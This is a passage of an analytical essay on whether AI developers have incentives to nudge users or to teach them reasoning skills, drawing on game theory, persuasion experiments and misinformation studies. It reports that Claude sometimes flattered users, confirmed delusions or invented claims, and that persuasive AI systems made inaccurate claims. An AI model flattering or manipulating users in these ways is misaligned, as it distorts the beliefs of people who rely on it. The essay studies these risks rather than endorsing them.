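The result changes if the players agree in one context and disagree in the other. Hertwig and Ryall show that if nudges work in both contexts, the policymaker never boosts. As an invented example, suppose the players agree about 80 of 100 decisions and disagree about 20, and each knows which action they want.

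| Policy | Policymaker's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge every time | 80 + 20 = 100 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| Boost at the start | 80 − 20 = 60 | 80 + 20 = 100 |

When the players agree, a boost and a nudge are equally good for the policymaker in that round. But after a boost, the policymaker gets two fewer points in every later disagreement, because the person does what suits her. Even one disagreement in 100 decisions makes nudging better for the policymaker, by 100 points to 98. Keeping the bias therefore has what economists call option value.

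The policymaker may even refuse a boost that would help both players immediately. Suppose that when the players agree, nudges don't work and the person's bias leads her to an action neither wants. A boost would turn a loss of one point into a gain of one point for each of them. But suppose they agree about only 20 of the 100 decisions. Without boosting, the policymaker gains a point on each of the 80 disagreements and loses one on each of the 20 agreements, for a score of 60. Boosting at the start reverses these gains and losses, for a score of −60. A policymaker who cares enough about later rounds will therefore let the person make mistakes that hurt them both. If they agree about 80 decisions instead, the two scores are swapped and the policymaker boosts.

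In this second case, a policymaker who cares less about the future is more likely to boost. Hertwig and Ryall point out that politicians who expect to leave office soon may therefore do some lasting good, since their successors will be the ones dealing with voters who are hard to nudge.

The threat of dismissal also helps, but only partly. In another version, the players always disagree, and the policymaker serves for three rounds. The person keeps score and pays a bonus at the end unless her total is negative. The policymaker always nudges in the first round, because a later boost can still save the bonus. It boosts later only if the person's results have put the bonus at risk and the bonus is large enough. If she does well by chance despite the nudges, the policymaker keeps nudging.

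Suppose a nudge gains the policymaker one point, a boost loses it one, and a nudged person still gets a good result 20% of the time. If the person's total is zero before the last round, boosting guarantees the bonus, while nudging leaves a 20% chance of it. With no discount for delay, the policymaker boosts only if the bonus is at least 2.5 points.

Developers can withhold boosts without bad motives. Hertwig and Ryall show that a well-meaning but biased policymaker can choose the same harmful nudges as a selfish one. A policymaker who shares a person's bias does nothing, because that person's mistakes look correct. Similarly, developers who think a "90% accurate" test is right about 90% of positive results would see no need to teach users otherwise.

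### Replacing the policymaker with a developer

A developer's interests sometimes conflict with its users'. It might sell advertising to a supplement company, earn commission on purchases, or want its assistant to give favourable answers about its own products. But several of the game's assumptions don't fit developers well.

| Assumption | Does it hold for an AI developer? |
|---|---|
| The players meet many times | Yes, for regular users |
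| Their goals sometimes conflict | Probably, though how often depends on how the company makes money |
| A boost is free and permanent | No. Lessons take effort, and their effects often fade |
| A boost makes later nudges useless | Only in part. Asking "half of what?" doesn't protect a user from order effects |
| Nudges work reliably | No. Reordering a reply usually changes few minds |
| Only the policymaker can remove the bias | No. Schools, books and rival assistants can teach the same skill |
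| The policymaker plans its moves | Not always. Training and product targets can shape an assistant without any such plan |

To strengthen their result, Hertwig and Ryall assumed that boosts are free, since a policymaker who refuses a free boost would also refuse an expensive one. But if boosts are expensive, a developer may withhold them to save money even if it has no wish to keep its power to steer users. Real boosts are also narrow and often fade, so they reduce that power less and give the developer less reason to withhold them.

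The game leaves out a commercial reason to withhold boosts, which is that developers could lose business. A user who can check health claims herself may ask the assistant fewer questions. That would hurt a developer that charges by use or shows advertisements with its answers. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee might benefit from spending less on computing, but only if she keeps subscribing.

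### How much influence is at stake?

The more an assistant can influence people, the more a developer could gain by keeping them easy to influence. Small changes in presentation have small effects, but an assistant that argues for a position can have much larger ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy questions.

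The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. In a later experiment, an AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average.

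The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling when their partner's claims were false.

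Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. However, people use assistants far more often than every few months, so a developer could renew the influence.

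These AI systems were instructed to persuade, so the results show what a developer could do rather than what ordinary assistants do. The results also suggest that learning about order effects would hardly help someone facing 37 claims in 15 minutes, but that lateral reading, a habit of checking sources, might. A developer that wanted to persuade its users would therefore have more reason to withhold lessons in lateral reading than explanations of order effects.

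### Koralus on nudging at scale

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that nudging through AI could weaken people's collective ability to correct mistakes, even if every nudge points towards the truth. He says science and markets adapt because many people respond separately to what they encounter and no central authority decides the result. He considers this ability to adapt more important than whether today's answers are right.

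Pension defaults show the difference. Enrolling employees in a fund that tracks the stock market may be good for most of them now. But if conditions change, people who have never had to think about their pensions may be slow to respond.

Older nudges affected only a few decisions, whereas an AI assistant could influence almost any of them. Koralus thinks this creates several dangers:

- Every nudge relies on some view of how the world works. If people meet most decisions through an assistant with a fixed view, they have fewer chances to discover that it is wrong.
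- Personalised nudges are hard to criticise publicly. If one person sees a warning about sugar and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about.
- Companies can learn to exploit an assistant's criteria, as some already do by tailoring web pages to appear in ChatGPT's answers.
- People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an assistant involved in all of them could change the standards by which they judge it.

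Koralus wants assistants to behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the questions a student needs to consider without trying to persuade her. He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", which means holding a judgement one would keep after considering the relevant questions. Suppose someone in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after careful thought. A banner showing today's most popular dish might lead her to a choice she wouldn't defend on reflection. A good question helps her reach one she would defend, and if it changes her mind, the new view is still her own.

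He also wants users to own and control these assistants, keep their conversations private, and choose among competing sets of questions developed by different communities. Users who want to learn how doctors assess a treatment could then add the questions doctors ask.

Koralus admits that questions can steer users too, and says the assistant must itself be seeking the truth. But users still have to trust the assistant's judgement about which questions matter, much as they have to trust a nudger's judgement about the answer.

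The argument about scale also applies more widely than he intends. If 100 million people get the same plain answer from one assistant, they will share its mistakes even if nobody nudged them. The danger comes from relying on a single source, so the remedy is more independent sources, whether or not they ask questions.

Sunstein is more hopeful about personalised nudges. Koralus himself cites evidence that warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control but annoy and influence people who don't need them. An assistant could show warnings only to the people they would help. It is also unclear how much more persuasive personalisation makes a message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages tailored to people's psychology were significantly more persuasive and another that found only small effects.

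### Would users choose an assistant that questions them?

Koralus relies partly on competition between assistants, and doubts that anyone would freely buy one that showed them unpleasant warnings. But people might also not buy one that challenged their beliefs. To study what users approve of in practice, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, by whether Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

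About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases daily. Severe risks to value judgements, such as a user handing all her moral decisions to Claude, were rarer but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

Milder problems were much more common on some topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought. A user who is excited about a supplement may therefore be at more risk from flattery than from invented evidence.

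In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a system trained to predict which replies people prefer sometimes favoured the riskier reply. Training an assistant on users' approval could therefore lead it to flatter them, even if the developer never decided to withhold a boost.

The study mainly measured the risk of harm. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in only 0.048% of conversations, though people may not return to report the consequences. Claude classified the conversations, and two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Users also choose which replies to rate, and a thumbs-up shows only that they liked a reply at the time. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

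The study didn't test lessons, so it can't show that users would dislike them. But a reply that explains why the supplement claim is weak may well get fewer thumbs-up than one that praises the user for looking after her health. The meal experiment also gave reason to be cautious about relying on users' ratings.

### Reasons to boost

Reputation gives developers a reason to teach, much as the threat of dismissal does in the game. But in the game, people can see how their decisions turn out. Someone who takes a useless supplement can't tell that it doesn't work, so she has no reason to blame the assistant. When users can't check a claim themselves, a developer's reputation depends more on journalists and researchers who can compare large numbers of users.

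Schools test students without AI, so they are better placed to notice whether an assistant has helped students learn or only completed their homework. After results like those from the Turkish mathematics classes, a developer that wants to sell to schools has good reason to show that students keep their skills. Large AI companies already offer learning modes that suit these customers.

Some adults also want to learn, or to protect themselves from their own habits, as people who installed the app one sec did. Hertwig and Ryall suggest there could be a market for tools that correct biases, and ask who would pay for them. If the buyers are mainly people who already reason well, the tools will do little for those who most need help.

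Competition can remove the reason to withhold a boost. In the first illustration, the policymaker loses 40 points by boosting. If a school or a rival is certain to teach the same skill, the developer loses those points whether or not it boosts, but it gets the credit if it teaches the skill first. Teaching users to check answers may also help them catch the assistant's mistakes before they cause harm and bad publicity.

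### Incentives are not evidence of conduct

None of this shows that any developer has withheld a boost to keep its users easy to influence. A developer whose assistant never offers lessons may be protecting its influence, but it may also have found that lessons didn't work, or never considered them. A learning mode doesn't prove good intentions either, since a developer may offer one because it sells well.

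Stronger evidence would be an internal record showing that a lesson improved users' judgement and that the company dropped it because those users then bought less. Outsiders could ask an assistant about pairs of similar claims, where the developer profits if users believe one but has no stake in the other, and compare how often the assistant offers to show them how to check each claim. If it regularly did so only for claims in which the developer had no stake, there would be reason to suspect the developer of withholding lessons for profit, although the pattern could also have arisen by accident in training.

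## When should an assistant nudge, boost or simply answer?

Even a developer that doesn't want to keep its users easy to influence has to decide when to teach them. In *When to consider boosting*, Hertwig (2017) gives policymakers six rules for choosing between a nudge and a boost. He argues that each suits different conditions and doesn't claim that either is better in general.

The supplement user has asked a question, so the assistant, unlike a canteen manager, can simply give her the best-supported answer and the main reasons for it, in whatever order is clearest. Where Hertwig recommends a nudge because people can't or won't learn, a plain answer will often help them as much without steering them.

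### Hertwig's six rules

Hertwig first notes that a default saves people the effort of deciding but leads to mistakes when it doesn't suit them. A lesson takes time, but he expects it to cause fewer mistakes because only people who want the skill will take it up. He treats the first four rules as requirements, so an intervention that breaks one can't make up for it by saving time or effort. Designers can weigh the last two against other advantages and disadvantages.

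| Hertwig's rule | What it means for an assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. If people lack the ability or motivation to learn, a nudge is likely to be more efficient | If the user is in a hurry, ill or interested only in the answer, don't make her take a lesson |
| 2. If people's goals are unknown, varied or in conflict, a boost causes fewer errors | If the right choice depends on what the user values, don't steer her towards one |
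| 3. If a nudge has to be hidden to work, it is paternalistic | Don't arrange a reply in a way you would be unwilling to explain beside it |
| 4. If the people who design choices may not be benevolent, boosts protect better | If the developer profits from one answer, show the evidence and how to check it elsewhere |
| 5. If the aim is lasting behaviour in many settings, boosts are more suitable | If the user keeps meeting the same kind of question, offer to teach her |
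| 6. If one method risks serious side effects, consider the other | Test what each feature does to beliefs it wasn't meant to change |

The first rule supports nudging less strongly than it seems to. Hertwig points out that people who are too tired or distracted to learn may also fail to opt out of a default that doesn't suit them. Similarly, a user who is too ill for a lesson is unlikely to notice that a reply is slanted, which is a good reason to give her a plain answer.

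Cancer screening shows how the second rule works. A man who tests positive on the PSA blood test has only a 19% chance of having prostate cancer, according to Hertwig's realistic figures. Reasonable men might differ on whether to have the test, so Hertwig thinks nudging everyone towards screening would be ethically controversial.

The formula for a nudge's effect on accuracy, *m*(*a* − *u*), supports him if an "accurate" choice means one that fits the person's own values. Suppose screening suits 60% of men, and 80% would choose what suits them after a plain answer. A nudge that leads a random 20% of them to choose screening lowers the share who choose well by 4 percentage points (0.2 × (60% − 80%)), even though screening suits most men. The rule still allows an assistant to state the figures, which are the same whatever a man values.

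The third rule is stricter than Bovens's requirement that a watchful person be able to spot each nudge. Hertwig adds that a nudge lacks public approval if most people would reject it once they knew its purpose.

The fourth rule covers self-protection as well as greed. Hertwig describes doctors who order unnecessary tests because they are afraid of being sued and concludes that patients need to understand the numbers themselves. An assistant that ends every health answer with "consult your doctor" may likewise be protecting its developer more than its user. It would help the user more by saying which symptoms need a doctor and why.

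For the sixth rule, Hertwig suggests that someone nudged into choosing a salad at lunch may feel free to eat more later. Nudges aimed at beliefs can have similar side effects. When a platform puts warnings on some false posts, people may find posts without warnings more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. An assistant that flags one weak claim in an article might likewise make the rest seem checked. Boosts can have side effects too. Hoes and colleagues found that media-literacy tips made people doubt true claims.

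The rules don't mention how reliable the designer is, but this matters at least as much for an assistant. If an assistant is often wrong about a type of question, a plain answer will mislead users and a nudge will mislead more of them. In that case, it should say it is unsure and point to an outside source. Higher stakes strengthen the case for an independent check, provided the user has time for one.

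### Nudges and boosts in the same experiment

Separate trials are hard to compare because they use different headlines, participants and measures. *Combating misinformation*, a "megastudy" by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, therefore tested nine interventions in an identical setting with 33,233 Americans. Participants saw true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of interventions improved discernment when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. The interventions work through different psychological mechanisms, so there seems to be no single right way to help.

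The results also hold outside America. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* reports that an accuracy prompt (a nudge) and brief digital literacy tips (a small boost) both generally improved the quality of the news people were willing to share.

*Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing* (Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer ranking. Warning labels, which are educative nudges, and media-literacy tips, which are boosts, substantially improved the quality of what people shared. Telling people about social norms helped modestly, and accuracy prompts, which are also nudges, helped only slightly. The type of intervention was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked.

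Gollwitzer and colleagues also used a drift-diffusion model to study how the interventions worked. In this model, a person starts somewhere between "share" and "don't share", moves towards one or the other as she takes in the headline, and decides when she reaches a boundary. Warning labels changed the starting point, so people leaned towards better news before they had considered the content. Tips worked later, by improving how people processed the content and making them more cautious, which in the model means moving the boundaries further apart.

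If the assistant labels a headline incorrectly, the label biases the reader toward the wrong judgment. A tip doesn't depend on anyone having judged that headline correctly, because it leaves the reader to respond to the content herself.

Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026), in *From TikTok to Telegram*, directly tested the effect of mistakes in interventions. They showed 1,004 people misinformation in TikTok videos, Telegram voice messages and posts on X, with one of five interventions. When the interventions worked flawlessly, people rated misinformation as less accurate if it came with a professional fact-check or indicators, which point out doubtful features of a post. Notes written by other users had a weaker effect. They report no such improvement from accuracy prompts or inoculation, and none of the five interventions significantly reduced people's intention to share misinformation.

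When the researchers introduced labeling errors, such as missing warnings or warnings on accurate posts, the improvements disappeared. A developer whose assistant often mislabels claims therefore can't count on the benefits that researchers find with perfect labels.

None of these experiments compared ways of writing an assistant's replies. They also mostly measured what people did during or soon after the help, which favours labels over lessons. A lesson could do worse than a label while both are available and still be the better choice for someone who will face many such claims without help.

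### Which do people prefer?

People tend to prefer methods that help them think. In a 2016 study of two representative American samples, Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers found that respondents supported most nudges. But respondents preferred reminders and educational opportunities to defaults and changes in the order of options, which they saw as more threatening to their autonomy. Sunstein reported a similar preference that year, though some people switched to the less reflective nudge when he asked them to assume it worked much better.

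These surveys asked about government policies, and people may want something different when they just need an answer. Participants in Hartwig and colleagues' experiment rated interventions they had seen. They found fact-checks, indicators and users' notes both more helpful and more annoying than accuracy prompts, which contain less information. They also found faulty interventions less helpful and more annoying than flawless ones.

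Designers could therefore lose users' goodwill by adding useful material to every reply. They would do better to let users choose between a plain answer, an answer that shows how the assistant checked it, and a lesson, and to make that choice easy to change. Most people will probably never change the setting, so its default matters. A plain answer with an optional lesson fits the first rule best because it assumes the least about what the user wants.

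### The burden of boosting

Herzog and Hertwig warn that boosts could create or worsen inequality because they require some ability and motivation. Facebook's tips, for instance, made no difference in a largely rural part of northern India.

But boosts can also narrow gaps. Herzog and Hertwig cite a short school programme that taught children to picture a goal, identify what might stop them and plan how to respond. The programme reduced the gap in higher education enrolment between richer and poorer families. Hertwig describes an app that gave short problems to parents who were anxious about maths, to do with their children at bedtime. After a school year, the children were almost three months ahead of a control group.

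The tips in Gollwitzer and colleagues' experiment also worked for people of different ages and political views, and for heavy and light users of social media. *A Unified Framework for Understanding and Intervening on False News Sharing*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, adds that the effects were consistent across levels of analytical thinking.

However, the researchers gave participants the tips, while an assistant's users choose whether to take a lesson. Suppose a lesson raises accuracy by 10 points for everyone who takes it, and 30% of graduates take it but only 10% of other users do. Average accuracy then rises by 3 points among graduates and 1 point among the rest, so the gap grows by 2 points. Designers can limit this by putting the simplest help, such as counts beside a percentage, in the answer itself, so users don't have to ask for it.

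Bovens raises a more basic worry, taken from Chater and Loewenstein, that boosts shift responsibility from the system to individuals. Hertwig and colleagues make the same complaint about nudges, and say governments like nudging partly because it doesn't require them to confront companies. Herzog and Hertwig defend boosts by saying that capable citizens provide a first response while slower changes to the system take effect.

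For a developer, the system includes its own assistant. Suppose an assistant gives ten million answers and 500,000 of them (5%) are wrong. If users who receive a tenth of the answers take a lesson and learn to catch half the errors they see, they will catch 25,000. Halving the error rate would prevent 250,000 errors without any effort from users. A developer that teaches users to check its answers but neglects to improve those answers is giving users work that it should do itself.

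*Nudge, Boost, or Design?* (Reijula, Kuorikoski and colleagues, 2024) argues that nudging and boosting both focus too much on individual decisions. Better individual reasoning isn't always enough to produce a good collective result, and sometimes it isn't needed. For example, each reader may sensibly decide that a dubious claim isn't worth ten minutes of checking, so nobody exposes it. Changing the rules or incentives may work better than improving each reader's judgement. If thousands of users ask about the same claim for a supplement, the assistant's developer could, with suitable privacy protections, tell independent fact-checkers that the claim is spreading and pay for one thorough check that everyone can read.

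### What developers ask of their models

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and it counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering. This clearly forbids slanting a reply to help a sponsor. It is less clear whether it forbids slanting one towards the truth, since a designer could argue that wanting users to be right is not an agenda.

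Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about method. Under it, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. A nudge that works by triggering a heuristic seems to break this rule even when it points towards the truth, but putting the best-supported answer first for clarity does not.

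Under the constitution, Claude should also encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on itself, but it need not teach in every reply. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so the test is whether she would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude. This is close to Hertwig's first rule. Both documents describe what the companies want, and their models may behave differently.

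### Three cases

A father writes that his three-year-old has just swallowed a button battery and asks whether it will pass on its own. The assistant should tell him to take her to an emergency department immediately, without waiting for symptoms, because these batteries can cause severe burns within hours. It shouldn't ask what he thinks, make him wait or explain how to judge medical websites.

Putting the instruction first will affect what the father does, but it is part of a plain answer because the assistant would use the same order if the child had swallowed something harmless and he could stay at home. If he isn't sure whether it was a battery or a coin, the assistant should still tell him to take the child in, since an unnecessary trip does far less harm than a missed battery. If he comes back another day, the assistant could explain how to store batteries safely.

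**A contested political question.** A woman asks whether her city should cap rents. Part of her question is factual, such as what happened to rents and the number of rental homes in cities that introduced caps. The assistant should answer that part directly and say how strong the evidence is, even if the answer favours one side.

The rest depends on how she weighs the interests of people who already have a flat against those of people looking for one. Hertwig's second rule applies, so the assistant shouldn't nudge her towards a verdict. It can set out the main arguments at similar length, in a random order, and in words that each side would accept. If she asks for the strongest case for a cap, it should write one, because she has chosen the slant herself. It might also offer to show her how to compare cities with and without caps, which would help her judge politicians' future claims about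 rents, whichever side she takes.

A student looks up about five unfamiliar websites a week for her essays and asks the assistant whether each is reliable. This is the best case for a boost, because she asks the question often and will sometimes have to answer it without the assistant, such as in an exam or a library.

Suppose an hour's lesson in lateral reading prevents one misjudgement for every ten websites she checks. She checks 150 websites over a 30-week academic year, so the lesson prevents 15 misjudgements, or one for every four minutes of teaching. But if the benefit disappears after two weeks, as it may have in the German trial, the lesson prevents only one. The assistant should therefore offer her six ten-minute exercises spread over the year instead of one long lesson, and the exercises should include as many reliable websites as unreliable ones.

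If she accepts, the assistant can ask her to investigate a website before it gives its own view, because she has agreed to be taught that way. It should still answer straight away if she says her essay is due in an hour.
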